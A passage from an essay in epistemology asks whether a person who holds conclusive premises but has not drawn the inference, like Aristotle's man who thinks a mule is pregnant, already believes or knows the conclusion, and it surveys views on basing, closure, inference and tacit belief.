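# Whether Having the Evidence Without Drawing the Inference Counts as Knowledge or Belief

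## Knowing the premises and missing the conclusion

One of the older problems in epistemology concerns a person who has conclusive evidence for something but has not drawn the conclusion. It may never have occurred to her, and she may even believe the opposite. Philosophers disagree about whether she already knows the conclusion, already believes it, or does neither until she has done the reasoning. The answer affects how many things a person believes at any one time, whether we automatically know what follows from what we know, and when it is fair to blame someone for missing a conclusion he had every means of reaching.

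Aristotle gives an early example in the *Prior Analytics*, his treatise on deductive argument. A man knows that every mule is sterile and that the animal in front of him is a mule, yet he thinks the animal is pregnant. Aristotle says this is possible because the man does not know that the animal is sterile "unless he considers the two propositions together".

Robin Smith (1989), in the notes to his translation of the *Prior Analytics*, explains that if knowing a provable truth is simply knowing premises from which one could prove it, then a man who knows the premises and denies the conclusion both knows and does not know the same thing. Smith locates Aristotle's solution in the man's failure to "reflect simultaneously" on the two premises. He adds that for Aristotle the inference apparently follows automatically once the man does so. If that is right, the man only needs to attend to both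 premises at once, without learning any further fact or skill.

### Aristotle's senses of "know"

Aristotle supports his verdict by distinguishing three senses of "know." A person may know the universal (every mule is sterile), know the particular case (this animal is sterile), or be exercising knowledge, which means using it at the moment. Smith finds two independent distinctions here, one between universal and particular knowledge and one between possessing knowledge and exercising it, so a person can have either kind without using it. The man with the mule fails to exercise the knowledge he has. His mistake also does not flatly contradict that knowledge. Aristotle says a real contradiction would require a syllogism, a piece of reasoning that led him to the opposite conclusion, and the man has not reasoned at all.

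The chapter is less consistent than this suggests. A little earlier, Aristotle writes that if a man thinks A belongs to everything to which B belongs, and knows that B belongs to D, then he knows that A belongs to D. At the end of the chapter, he argues that someone who identifies B with C and A with B will also think that C is A. Smith takes that closing passage to mean that whoever believes a set of premises believes whatever they entail. If that were true without restriction, the man would believe that his mule is sterile after all. Smith suspects that Aristotle wrote the passage earlier, when he understood the problem less well. The two positions that later philosophers defend against each other thus appear within a page of one another.

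Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, a work on scientific knowledge, begins with a related case. A student knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. When his teacher shows him a figure inscribed in a semicircle, he recognises it as a triangle and in the same moment grasps that its angles add up to two right angles. Aristotle says that beforehand "in a manner he knew, in a manner not". He knew it universally, but not without qualification, since he did not know that this triangle existed. In a later passage, quoted by Elvidge (2023) in *How Does Aristotle Understand the Paradox of the Meno?*, Aristotle says that whoever knows the rule about triangles potentially knows it of the isosceles triangle, even if he has not realised that the isosceles is a triangle.

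Aristotle draws the distinction to escape a dilemma from Plato's *Meno*. Either a person already knows what he is inquiring into and has no need to inquire, or he does not know it and cannot tell what to look for. Aristotle also considers another solution, using the example of a man who says he knows that every pair is even and is then shown a pair he did not know existed. Some people replied that the man knew only that everything he knows to be a pair is even. Aristotle rejects this because nobody proves theorems only about the numbers they happen to know of. The proof covers every pair, and so does the man's knowledge. Aristotle describes how the man stands towards the hidden pair by saying that "he knows it universally".

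According to Elvidge, Jonathan Barnes, who translated the *Posterior Analytics*, objected that Aristotle never explains why knowing a universal should even seem to bring knowledge of each instance. He also objected that Aristotle's account of the sense in which it does so "foists an entirely unnatural sense upon it". Benjamin Morison replied with the example of a girl called Angela. She knows the rule against eating cookies, but her parents have just made a batch and she has not found out about it. Morison holds that it would be more natural to say that Angela knows she ought not to eat these cookies than to say that she doesn't.

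Elvidge sides with Barnes. He suggests that saying yes expresses confidence that Angela will know what to do when she sees the cookies. The question sounds strange for cookies she will never come across. He also asks whether someone who knows that all atoms are made of protons thereby knows some 10<sup>80</sup> things, one for each atom. Anyone willing to count knowledge generously could accept that number, but the point about expectation is a good one, and the mule case strengthens it. We can credit Angela in advance because she has not yet seen the cookies. The man had his chance to apply the rule when he met the mule, and he came away believing the opposite, so it would be odd in ordinary speech to say he knows this animal is sterile.

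Aristotle may still have been responding to a real problem. Elvidge traces the idea of potential knowledge to a puzzle about where the conclusion of a deduction comes from. The learner takes in little or nothing from outside and ends up with knowledge that he lacked, so the knowledge can seem to have been in him already. The term "potential knowledge" expresses that thought harmlessly, because it describes how close he was to knowing and leaves open whether being that close is a way of knowing.

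In the *Theaetetus*, Plato draws a related distinction between possessing knowledge and "having" it. A man who has bought a cloak but is not wearing it possesses it without "having" it, and a man with an aviary possesses all his pigeons while holding none of them. Similarly, an arithmetician who counts is hunting for something he already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* describes this as a contrast between latent and active knowledge. Plato wanted it to explain how someone could think that five and seven make eleven (he catches the wrong bird), but the explanation fails because mixing up two pieces of knowledge is no less puzzling than mixing up two numbers. The distinction between storing knowledge and using it still holds. But catching a pigeon represents remembering, and nothing in the aviary corresponds to inferring a new conclusion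 from two things one already knows.

### Knowledge, belief, evidence and inference

The *Theaetetus* is also the usual starting point for defining knowledge. Plato argues that true belief is not enough, because a skilled lawyer can talk a jury into a belief that happens to be true without giving the jurors knowledge. Theaetetus then proposes that knowledge is true belief "with an account", and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes Socrates' several attempts to say what an account is, all of which fail. The modern version of the proposal is that knowledge is at least justified true belief. For the man to know that his mule is sterile, the mule must be sterile, he must believe that it is, and he must have good enough reasons for believing it. The words "at least" are needed because all three conditions can hold by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly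 twelve hours earlier.

The man with the mule seems to meet every condition in this definition except belief. The conclusion is true, and he has excellent reasons for it. Philosophers call this propositional justification, which a person can have without holding the belief. Anyone who wants to say that he knows the conclusion must therefore argue either that he does believe it or that knowledge doesn't require belief.

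The ancient verdicts should be read in these terms with caution, for two reasons. First, Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, points out that *gnôsis*, commonly translated as "knowledge" in the first sentence of the *Posterior Analytics*, covers even the perception of animals, and she prefers "cognition". On her reading, Aristotle thinks a person has knowledge proper that something is so only if he has a good argument for it. Second, Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, opens with a quotation that separates knowledge of truths from knowledge of things, as French separates *savoir* from *connaître*. Smith notes that Aristotle's phrasing here falls between the two, roughly "he knows C, that it is two right angles". The modern debate is about whether the man knows the truth *that* this mule is sterile, however well acquainted he is with the mule.

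An occurrent belief is one that a person is thinking of at the moment. A standing belief persists while the person is thinking about something else or is asleep. Nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing at any given time, including, most of the time, the belief that mules are sterile. So the man's failure to think "this animal is sterile" does not by itself show that he does not believe it. Aristotle also does not need to suppose that the man has forgotten either premise. The man might think clearly about the sterility of mules at breakfast and about this animal's parentage at noon, but never think of the two together.

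Evidence raises a similar question of availability. A letter I have never opened may be evidence about my grandfather, but it is not evidence I possess. To possess evidence is to know it, or at least believe it with good reason, so that one can draw on it in deciding what else to believe. How easily one must be able to draw on it is disputed. If only what is now before the mind counts, a person possesses very little evidence, but if everything in memory counts, she possesses facts she could never recall. The man with the mule is a clear case because he passes any moderate test, since he would give either premise at once when asked. He possesses each piece of his evidence, and together the pieces prove the conclusion.

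A thinker makes an inference when she starts from premises she accepts and comes to accept a conclusion because of them. Implication is a relation between propositions, and it holds whether or not anybody notices. Smith reports that the logician John Corcoran distinguished a set of premises and a conclusion they imply from the reasoning that makes the implication evident. Aristotle's definition of a deduction requires a result different from the things supposed, so simply repeating a premise does not qualify. The two propositions about the mule imply that the animal is sterile, but the man has not inferred it. He would not have inferred it either if he had guessed the right answer without relying on what he knew about mules.

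### Three ways to miss a conclusion

Ask three people whether the animal in the field could be pregnant, and all three may say yes for quite different reasons.

One of them knows that mules are sterile but takes the animal for a horse, so she lacks the premise that this is a mule. People in her position need information, as the geometry student does before the teacher shows him the figure and Angela does before she finds the cookies.

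In the next case, Aristotle's man has both premises, that the animal is a mule and that mules cannot breed, but has not connected them. Telling him that the animal is a mule would tell him nothing new. Checking that he has both premises is difficult in practice, because asking "Is that a mule?" and then "Can mules breed?" may well prompt him to draw the inference he was thought to have missed.

The last person worked out a year ago that this particular animal is sterile. The conclusion is in her memory, but either she cannot recall it, or it comes to mind and she dismisses it as a guess. Plato's arithmetician, who searches for a number he already knows, illustrates the first, milder problem. A stock example of the second is the unconfident examinee, who gives the right answer from memory while convinced that she is making it up. The last person has already drawn the inference, so her difficulty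 is with retrieval or confidence, and a reminder or some reassurance might cure it.

These cases are easy to confuse. Morison's example persuades, to the extent that it does, because Angela lacks a premise and we trust her to act well once she has it. It gives little support to the claim that a man who has both premises, but holds a belief contrary to the conclusion, knows the conclusion. Similarly, people often know things they cannot recall on demand, but this does not show that they know things they have never worked out.

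Philosophers have defended five answers about whether the man believes or knows that the mule is sterile. The strictest is that he does neither until he draws the inference. A more generous view is that people already believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs, even those they have never thought about. On a third view, the mind consists of several separate bodies of information, so a person can have a fact available for one question and lack it for another. A fourth view drops the requirement that knowledge involve belief, so a person can know something he does not believe. The fifth is that the man does not yet know but is in a position to know, which is a separate status with its own responsibilities.

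## The view that without the inference there is no belief and no knowledge

On the strictest answer, the man with the mule neither believes nor knows that the animal is sterile, because he has never concluded that it is. Someone who holds this view can grant that the man's evidence is conclusive, but evidence only gives him a reason to believe. To know that the animal is sterile, he must believe it for that reason. If a coin toss persuaded him instead, he would have a true belief and excellent evidence for it, but he still would not know, because his belief would not be based on that evidence.

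The view does not require a person to keep the conclusion in mind. Once they have worked it out, it can become a standing belief, and they can know it even while asleep.

### Having reasons and believing for them

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, gives a more realistic version of the coin toss. Two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, pay close attention through the same trial and acquire the same good reasons for thinking that the defendant, Mr Mansour, is guilty. He is guilty, and both jurors come to believe it. Only Miss Knowit knows it, because she believes it on the basis of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because Mr Mansour looks suspicious.

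Both jurors have propositional justification, since both have good enough reasons to believe that Mansour is guilty. A third juror who heard the same evidence but remained undecided would have it too. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, which requires actually holding the belief and holding it in the right way. The man with the mule is worse placed than the undecided juror, because he resembles a juror who heard all the evidence and voted to acquit.

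On the standard account, doxastic justification is propositional justification plus basing. That is, a person's belief is justified when she has good reasons for it and bases it on them. Turri quotes half a dozen epistemologists who say roughly this. Two of them, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, write that someone might have a good reason available but "never make the connection", a description that also fits Aristotle's man.

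Even philosophers who think justification depends only on evidence need a notion of this kind. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that a belief is justified for a person exactly when it fits her evidence. They consider Hilary Kornblith's character Alfred, who is justified in believing *p* and *if p then q*. Alfred also believes *q*, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence. He distrusts *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from those two premises to *q*. Feldman and Conee reply that believing *q* is justified for Alfred, but his belief is not "well-founded". A well-founded belief must be based on evidence that the person has and that the belief fits, and no larger body of her evidence may count against it.

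Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, describe two main kinds of account of basing a belief on a reason. On causal accounts, the reason must cause the belief. But evidence can cause a belief without being the person's reason for it, as it would if the fingerprint evidence made a juror faint and she came round from the bump on her head convinced of Mansour's guilt. On doxastic accounts, the person must believe that her reason supports what she believes. But she can believe this without basing her belief on that reason. Someone who decides that he never believes anything false could cite this in support of every belief he has, though none of them would really be based on it. Some philosophers require both conditions.

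Silva and Oliveira report a suggestion from Thomas Kelly that is more useful in practice. He suggests identifying a person's reasons for a belief by the conditions under which she would keep it. If a man who inferred that an animal is sterile from its being a mule is told that it is a horse, he should drop the conclusion, whereas a man who reached the same belief by tossing a coin has no cause to change his mind.

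One can also argue that justified belief needs no basing. An act can be morally permissible whatever its motive: a man who rescues a drowning child acts permissibly even if he means to harm the child years later. If "justified" means "permissible" for beliefs too, then Miss Not's belief is justified, whatever led her to it. Silva sets out this argument without endorsing it. Oliveira replies that we do not choose our beliefs as we choose our actions. On his account, a justified belief is one that meets an ideal, plausibly that of believing the right thing for the right reason. Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to weaken the strict view. Someone could accept that Miss Not's belief is permissible and still deny that it is knowledge, and the man with the mule does not hold the belief he would be permitted to hold.

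### Using the reasons well

Turri thinks the standard account fails because a person can base a belief on good reasons but reason badly from them. He imagines two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, who each know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the murder weapon. Both conclude that he is guilty, Miss Proper by reasoning that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, and Miss Improper by reasoning that they make it overwhelmingly likely according to the tea leaves. Both base their beliefs on the evidence, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified.

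Turri also offers a case that avoids the obvious reply that Miss Improper has added a bad reason to her good ones. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Mr Ponens uses *modus ponens*. Mr Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls "modus profusus", which lets him infer anything from any two premises. He reaches the right answer from the right premises, but his reasoning is worthless. Turri compares this to a carpenter who uses fine tools and good timber but still builds a bad deck.

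Turri therefore reverses the order of explanation. He proposes that when a person has propositional justification for a claim, she has it because she has at least one way of coming to believe the claim that would make her belief doxastically justified. Alvin Goldman made a similar reversal in 1979, in terms of reliable ways of forming beliefs. Turri does not claim that having such a way is always enough. A logic student who knows the rules could prove one of De Morgan's laws and then justifiably believe that he had proved it, but before he starts, he has no justification for believing that he has proved it.

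On this proposal, the man has justification for thinking the mule is sterile because he can put his two premises together. The inference would then help to explain even the justification he has before he draws it.

The hard case for this proposal is a man who cannot draw the conclusion. Turri describes Ron, who knows that invading Iran would be catastrophically stupid, and that if it would be, the United States ought not to do it. Years of talk radio have left Ron psychologically unable to believe that there is any country the United States ought not to invade. He still seems to have justification for believing that it ought not to invade Iran. Turri answers that we judge Ron by what a normal adult could do. But he also imagines Cedric, the world's most brilliant logician, who has justification for theorems that no normal adult could prove, and he judges Cedric by Cedric's own abilities.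 Because the standard shifts from person to person, it is hard to find a case that could count against the proposal.

Volpe (2017), in *Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, argues that the reversal was unnecessary. The cases of Mr Lacy and Miss Improper show that a person must use her reasons in a rationally appropriate way. If we add that requirement to the standard account, it handles both cases, and propositional justification can remain the more basic notion. Silva and Oliveira consider a similar repair, "proper basing", and suggest that Miss Improper's reasoning seems improper because she has, or ought to have, evidence that tea leaves are unreliable. If she had good evidence that they were trustworthy, her reasoning would no longer seem improper.

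Silva and Oliveira support the diagnosis with Silva's case of another juror, Miss Stubborn. She reasons exactly as Miss Proper does, but only after Sherlock Holmes has told her that the evidence does not make Mansour's guilt likely. Holmes is wrong this time, but she has every reason to trust his judgment over her own. She admits this and draws her conclusion anyway. Her belief seems unjustified, although she follows a good line of reasoning from good evidence. Silva and Oliveira also point out that, on Goldman's form of the reversal, whether a person has justification would depend on how human psychology happens to work, and reasons would lose their central place in the theory of knowledge.

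These criticisms show that Turri's cases do not require the reversal. But "rationally appropriate" and "proper" still need explaining. One of Volpe's explanations is that the belief must come from a genuine logical or probabilistic competence, which is close to what Turri wanted. The two sides disagree about which notion is more basic, but they agree that a person with good reasons can fail to know because of what she does with them, which is all the strict view requires.

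Volpe also distinguishes two senses in which the man with the mule might have justification. In the first, we sometimes credit people with reasons they could not use. Peppe, an Italian activist in one of Volpe's examples, knows that leaving the euro would be a disaster and that Italy should not leave if it would be. But a drug has impaired his logic, and he plans to defer to an online survey. We still say he has justification for believing that Italy should not leave, because any normal person with his evidence would have it. In a more everyday sense, Volpe argues, a person has justification only if he could fairly easily form the justified belief himself, given everything else he believes. Aristotle's man has justification in this stricter sense if, as Aristotle apparently thought, he would draw the conclusion as soon as he considered the premises together. He would lack it if he were so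 sure the animal was pregnant that he would sooner deny it was a mule.

### Closure with and without the deduction

Many philosophers accept some principle of closure, according to which knowledge extends to what follows from it. Turri quotes a simple version that Stewart Cohen discusses, which amounts to this:

A person S who knows both that *p* is true and that *p* entails *q* also knows that *q* is true.

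Read literally, this principle threatens the strict view, because it doesn't mention S's believing *q* or doing any reasoning. It may not apply to Aristotle's man, since he may never have considered what his two premises entail. But suppose that last week he completed a logic worksheet containing this argument: every mule is sterile; the animal in the north field is a mule; so the animal in the north field is sterile. He correctly marked the argument as valid without asking whether the premises were true. Today he knows each premise and still knows that together they entail the conclusion, but he looks over the fence and thinks that the animal is pregnant. The simple principle, extended to cover two premises, implies that he knows it is sterile.

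Cohen did not intend this. In a note that Turri quotes, he grants that S may not believe *q*, or may believe it for a reason other than the entailment, and says that S is then still "in a position to know" it. To know *q*, S need only believe it on the basis of seeing that it follows.

More careful versions put that remaining step into the principle itself. Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne have both defended closure in roughly this form:

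If S knows that *p*, competently deduces *q* from *p*, and thereby comes to believe *q*, while continuing to know that *p*, then S knows that *q*.

Each condition excludes an earlier case. "Competently" excludes Mr Lacy, and "thereby" excludes Alfred and the man who tossed a coin. The principle does not apply to the man with the worksheet, because he has deduced nothing. This does not show that he lacks the knowledge, since the principle describes one way of gaining knowledge, not necessarily the only way. The strict verdict on him comes from the requirement that he believe the conclusion.

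The condition that S must continue to know the premises matters more in the mule case than it may seem to. When the man notices that his beliefs conflict, he can conclude either that the animal is sterile and its belly is swollen for some other reason, or that it is pregnant and therefore not a mule. Logic requires only that he give up at least one of his three beliefs. If he gives up the belief that the animal is a mule, he no longer knows one of the premises, and a deduction from it would not give him knowledge. For someone who already believes the opposite, drawing the inference therefore includes deciding which belief to give up, and his earlier evidence did not settle which one.

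Another difficulty is that when an argument has many premises, each can be very probable while the conclusion is not. If a hundred independent premises are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 37 per cent. Some philosophers therefore accept closure for deductions from one premise but doubt it for deductions from many. The difficulty hardly affects the man with the mule, because he has only two premises and both are well supported.

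The simple principle is at least limited to consequences that S knows to be consequences. Without that limit, everyone would know everything that follows from what they know, a result called logical omniscience. Feldman and Conee suggest a similar limit for justification. A person's ordinary evidence has infinitely many consequences, and it does not make it evident that all of them follow, so believing them all would not fit her evidence. On this view, we lack even propositional justification for many remote theorems, whereas the sterility of the mule is only one obvious step away.

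### Why the missing step is not another premise

After the worksheet, the man believes that every mule is sterile, that this is a mule, and that if both of these are true then this animal is sterile. Yet he still has not concluded that it is sterile. This is puzzling because it is natural to think of an inference as the discovery of the conditional, which he already believes.

Lewis Carroll made a joke of this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but does not yet accept the conclusion Z, which follows from them. He challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to accept a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and Achilles keeps adding claims of this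 kind, but the Tortoise never accepts Z.

Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, draws the usual lesson that following a rule of inference is not relying on another premise. If it were, a person would need a further rule for using that premise. Claims like C may still be useful, since a beginner who had not noticed that A and B lead to Z might learn something by being told C. But at some point she has to infer something new from what she accepts, and she can't do that just by accepting more premises.

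By making the inference, the man with the mule gains a belief, though no new fact about mules. This belief depends on the other two, so he should give it up if either turns out to be false. It can also guide what he does, and he stops preparing for a foal.

But an inference is more than one thought causing another. Suppose that thinking about mules always makes the man gloomy, and that whenever he is gloomy he decides that some animal is barren. His two premises might then cause the right conclusion without his having inferred it. In *What Is Inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2014) proposed a condition that would exclude such cases. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. The gloomy man does not meet this condition, because he does not take his premises to support his conclusion.

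The condition is plausible, but it may lead back to the Tortoise's regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do, then the thinker has one more belief, much like Achilles' C, and we can ask how she gets from it and the premises to the conclusion. If she must take this larger set to support the conclusion, she needs a further belief about that set, and so on without end. Saying that she is following a general rule does not obviously help. To apply the rule she must recognise that these premises are an instance of it, and if that recognition is itself an inference, the same question arises again. Boghossian saw the difficulty and suggested that philosophers may have to treat rule-following as a basic notion they cannot analyse further.

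Critics also object that the condition is too hard for simple thinkers to meet. Turri makes a closely related point about having justification. Young children may lack the concept of evidence, and so be unable to believe that one thing is evidence for another, yet they are justified in believing a great deal. A defender of Boghossian's condition can reply that taking premises to support a conclusion is a weaker state than believing that they do. It might be more like seeing the conclusion as settled by the premises, or just being ready to give it up if the premises fail. A weaker state is easier to attribute to a child and carries less risk of a regress. But a very weak state may no longer exclude the gloomy man, who might also lose his conclusion if he lost the premises that make him gloomy.

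The strict view is least developed in its account of what inference is. Its defenders can say that inference is a competent response to reasons, and they can give clear examples of people who have not drawn an inference, but they have no agreed account of what the response consists in.

### The expert and the novice birdwatcher

The strict view relies on a distinction between the evidence a person has and what she does with it. An example in *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) challenges that distinction. An expert and a novice birdwatcher get an equally good look at a bird in a nearby tree, and we are to assume that it looks exactly the same to both. The expert knows at once that it is a woodpecker, but the novice has no good reason to think so. If they have the same evidence, then what a person has reason to believe must depend on skill as well as evidence.

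Feldman and Conee deny that the expert and the novice have the same evidence, because the expert also knows what woodpeckers look like, and that knowledge is evidence too. Poston (2024), in *Experience, plausibility, and evidence*, gives the same explanation of a similar case, in which two people look at a hornbeam tree and only one can identify it. The expert's background knowledge makes it plausible that a tree with that appearance is a hornbeam. Others doubt that the bird or tree would look the same to both people. Hauptfeld holds that only consciously accessible evidence can justify a belief, and concludes that expert and novice must differ in their conscious experience. *Forming Impressions* allows that an expert's experience may present more than a novice's does, as sharper eyesight would, or that it may justify more only with the help of background information.

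The appeal to background knowledge seems right in the woodpecker case. Once the novice learns that birds with that look are woodpeckers, he can draw the conclusion as well as anyone. He lacked a premise, so his ignorance differs in kind from that of the man with the mule.

Kearl tests the explanation with a harder case. Ed, an expert, and Neil, a novice, hear a song that both recognise as sounding like a predatory bird's. Neil concludes that there is a predatory bird in the brush. Ed concludes only that there is either a predatory bird or a mimic. Both conclusions are reasonable, because Neil has never heard of birds that mimic others, and here Ed's training justifies the more cautious conclusion. Kearl accepts that background knowledge can explain this case too, since Ed knows that such a song comes from one or the other. But he denies that it can explain every skill, because we need some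 skills, such as generalising from past cases, to acquire any background knowledge.

His example is an urn known to hold a hundred balls. Moe has seen 99 drawn, all black, and concludes that the last one is black. But his most trusted colleagues have told him, wrongly, that 99 black balls do not make it probable that the hundredth is black, and he believes them. If the ability to generalise consisted in believing that such evidence makes such conclusions probable, Moe would have lost it. He still has it, since he uses it. We could instead require a competent person to have the right belief about her evidence, the right belief about how that belief supports her conclusion, and so on, but then she would need infinitely many beliefs. Kearl points out that this is the Tortoise's regress again.

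Someone who wants to explain everything by evidence could call the ability itself a kind of evidence, though not a belief. Kearl replies that the ability does not work like evidence, because Moe's skill at generalising does not make it any more likely that the last ball is black. The 99 black balls make that more likely, and the skill guides what he concludes from them.

Moe is also awkward for Boghossian's condition. He seems to infer that the last ball is black while believing that his premises do not make it probable, so either he is not really inferring or taking premises to support a conclusion is not the same as believing that they do. Whether he has a justified belief is less clear. Kearl credits him with a reasonable inference that falls short of the ideal. Yet Moe is in almost the same position as Miss Stubborn, who ignored Sherlock Holmes and whose belief seemed unjustified. The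 strict view is compatible with either verdict, since both Moe and Miss Stubborn do more than have the evidence.

The other relevant case in *Internalism Defended* concerns logic. A teaching assistant and a beginning student both know that a sentence is true. The assistant can see that several other sentences follow from it, but the student can't. Feldman and Conee treat this like the woodpecker case, saying that the assistant is familiar with logical consequence and that the student could come to share that familiarity. But the student needs a different remedy, which is practice in drawing conclusions. If the assistant tells her that the other sentences follow, she can accept them on trust, but she will be just as lost at the next exercise. Carroll's dialogue gives a reason to think that no list of further truths could replace that practice.

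One novice therefore needs a fact about woodpeckers, and the other needs an ability. The man with the mule needs neither. If he were shown any other mule and asked whether it could be pregnant, he would say no and give the right reason. On the strict view, he fails to know that this animal is sterile only because he has not used the information he has. That is easy to accept of a man who thinks the animal is pregnant, but it is harder to say what would count as using the information. The expert identifies the woodpecker at once, with no conscious step from premises to conclusion. If inferences can be that quick and unconscious, a person may have drawn many that she could not report.

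## The view that obvious conclusions are already believed

Quick, unconscious inference might explain how people come to believe some things they cannot remember concluding. But people also seem to believe countless things they have never considered. Daniel Dennett remarked that nobody would find it news that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, but he guessed that "it hadn't occurred to any of you before just now". Most people would say they believed it before he brought it up. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, quote Dennett's remark as part of a perennial criticism of the idea that beliefs are representations in the mind.

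Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, shows how numerous tacit beliefs can be. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, fewer than a million, and so on without end. She would readily agree to each claim, would be surprised to learn that it was false, and relies on it when she acts. Even without the large numbers, she has a billion beliefs about the beer if they vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possible values for each.

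Philosophers call a standing belief tacit if the person never separately thought or stored its content. Some mule cases seem to involve tacit belief. Suppose a farmer knows that mules are sterile and that Bess is a mule. She moves her mares out of the field whenever the stallion is there but leaves Bess in it, and she has never considered whether Bess might have a foal. It is natural to say that she believes Bess will not have one. On the strict view, she does not believe this unless she has drawn the inference without noticing.

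### A stored core and its obvious consequences

Many philosophers of mind are representationalists. They hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it, perhaps something like a sentence, that one can use in reasoning and in deciding what to do. If each belief needed its own sentence, Cynthia would need infinitely many. Schwitzgebel points out that even if she stored only one in a hundred of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would still have ten million representations of one trivial matter.

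Hartry Field, William Lycan and Gilbert Harman distinguished the beliefs a person stores from those that follow easily from them. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman says that a person implicitly believes something if she has no separate representation of it but could easily infer it from what she explicitly believes. Someone who explicitly believes that the earth has exactly one sun implicitly believes that it does not have two. Harman also thought it sensible to leave most trivial consequences unstored, because people should not clutter their minds with them.

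Cynthia's core belief might be that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. It follows at once that there are fewer than five. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the door is in the fridge, so there is cheap beer in the fridge. Like the conclusion about Bess, this one requires combining several stored facts.

Schwitzgebel objects that this makes the standard case of belief rare, since nearly everything Cynthia believes about the beer would be tacit. Also, nobody in ordinary life distinguishes her core beliefs from closely related ones. We would describe her in the same way whether she stored the fact that there is beer in the fridge, the fact that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, both, or neither.

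Another possibility is that beliefs are like maps, which represent many facts at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives the example of moving a mountain farther north on a map, which also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the oasis from it. If beliefs work this way, many obvious consequences need no separate storage or derivation. But it is then unclear how anyone could have inconsistent beliefs without keeping several maps, and Aristotle's man does have inconsistent beliefs. Theories that describe a person's beliefs by the possible worlds he has not ruled out face a similar difficulty.

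There may also be beliefs that do not follow from anything in the core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that almost always plays to get its queen out early. Its programmers never gave it that aim or any instruction from which the aim quickly follows. The habit emerges from the rest of its programming. Most philosophers would not say that the program believes it should get its queen out early, but a person might have a belief in a similar way. If so, we would credit him with the belief because of how he behaves, regardless of what he has stored.

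### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists think belief consists in behaviour of this kind, together with thoughts and feelings. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, objects when anyone denies it, skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. For Ryle, the belief is the readiness to do all these things, and we do not need to find a further state inside the skater that causes them.

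Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops this into a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that we tend to associate with a belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the cluster includes saying so when asked, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and feeling surprised on finding none. A person has the belief if she matches the stereotype well enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Circumstances can also excuse a person who fails to show one, as when Joe believes that he has beer but keeps quiet about it in front of a thirsty guest because he is stingy.

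In *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures, the philosopher H. H. Price notes that people use what they believe as a premise in every kind of reasoning, not only in deciding what to do. Schwitzgebel accordingly includes in the pattern a disposition to draw conclusions that a belief entails, such as that there is beer in the house.

Tacit beliefs need no special treatment on this account. Cynthia would agree that she has fewer than 101 beers, and be surprised to find more, just as readily as she would for any belief she has put into words. The farmer who leaves Bess with the stallion already acts like someone who believes that Bess cannot foal.

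### Audi's distinction

Both accounts may count too much as belief. Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) addresses this problem by distinguishing a dispositional belief, which a person already holds, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief if the question comes up.

Audi compares the mind to a computer. A person's current thoughts are like the text on the screen. Her dispositional beliefs are like text in the computer's memory, which she can bring up by scrolling. What she is merely disposed to believe is like the answer to a sum the computer has not yet done. The computer has the numbers and the rules for adding them, but the answer is neither on the screen nor in memory.

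He argues that a disposition to believe is not yet a belief, because different things must happen before the thought comes to mind. A person with a dispositional belief only has to retrieve something she already believes, whereas a person with a disposition to believe has to form a new belief. Being ready to acquire a state is not the same as being in it, just as someone who would catch measles if exposed does not yet have measles.

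People can form beliefs very quickly, so a prompt answer does not show that a person already had the belief. A man shouting over the music at a party will agree at once, if asked, that he is talking loudly, yet he may have been too absorbed in the conversation to have any belief about how loud he was. Perhaps everyone likewise formed the belief about Dennett's zebras on hearing his remark, and it came so easily that it felt familiar. This would explain why we all agree with Dennett, and we would not have to suppose that we already had countless beliefs about what animals do not wear.

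The farmer's behavior is harder to explain this way, because nobody has asked her anything. She treats Bess differently from the mares, and a belief she is only ready to form cannot yet guide her. A defender of Audi can reply that the farmer's stored beliefs about mules and about Bess guide her directly. But the belief that mules are sterile gives her no reason to leave Bess in the field unless she connects it with Bess, and once she does, it is hard to say what more she would need in order to believe that Bess is sterile. Rose and Schaffer later use dispositional belief to defend the claim that knowledge requires belief, so it matters how widely the notion applies.

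### Three conclusions from one number

Suppose Cynthia knows by heart that her library card number is 8,616,460,799, and she knows ordinary arithmetic. It follows that the number is greater than a million, that it is not divisible by 3, and that it is the product of the primes 89,681 and 96,079. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons chose this number in 1874 and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know its factors.

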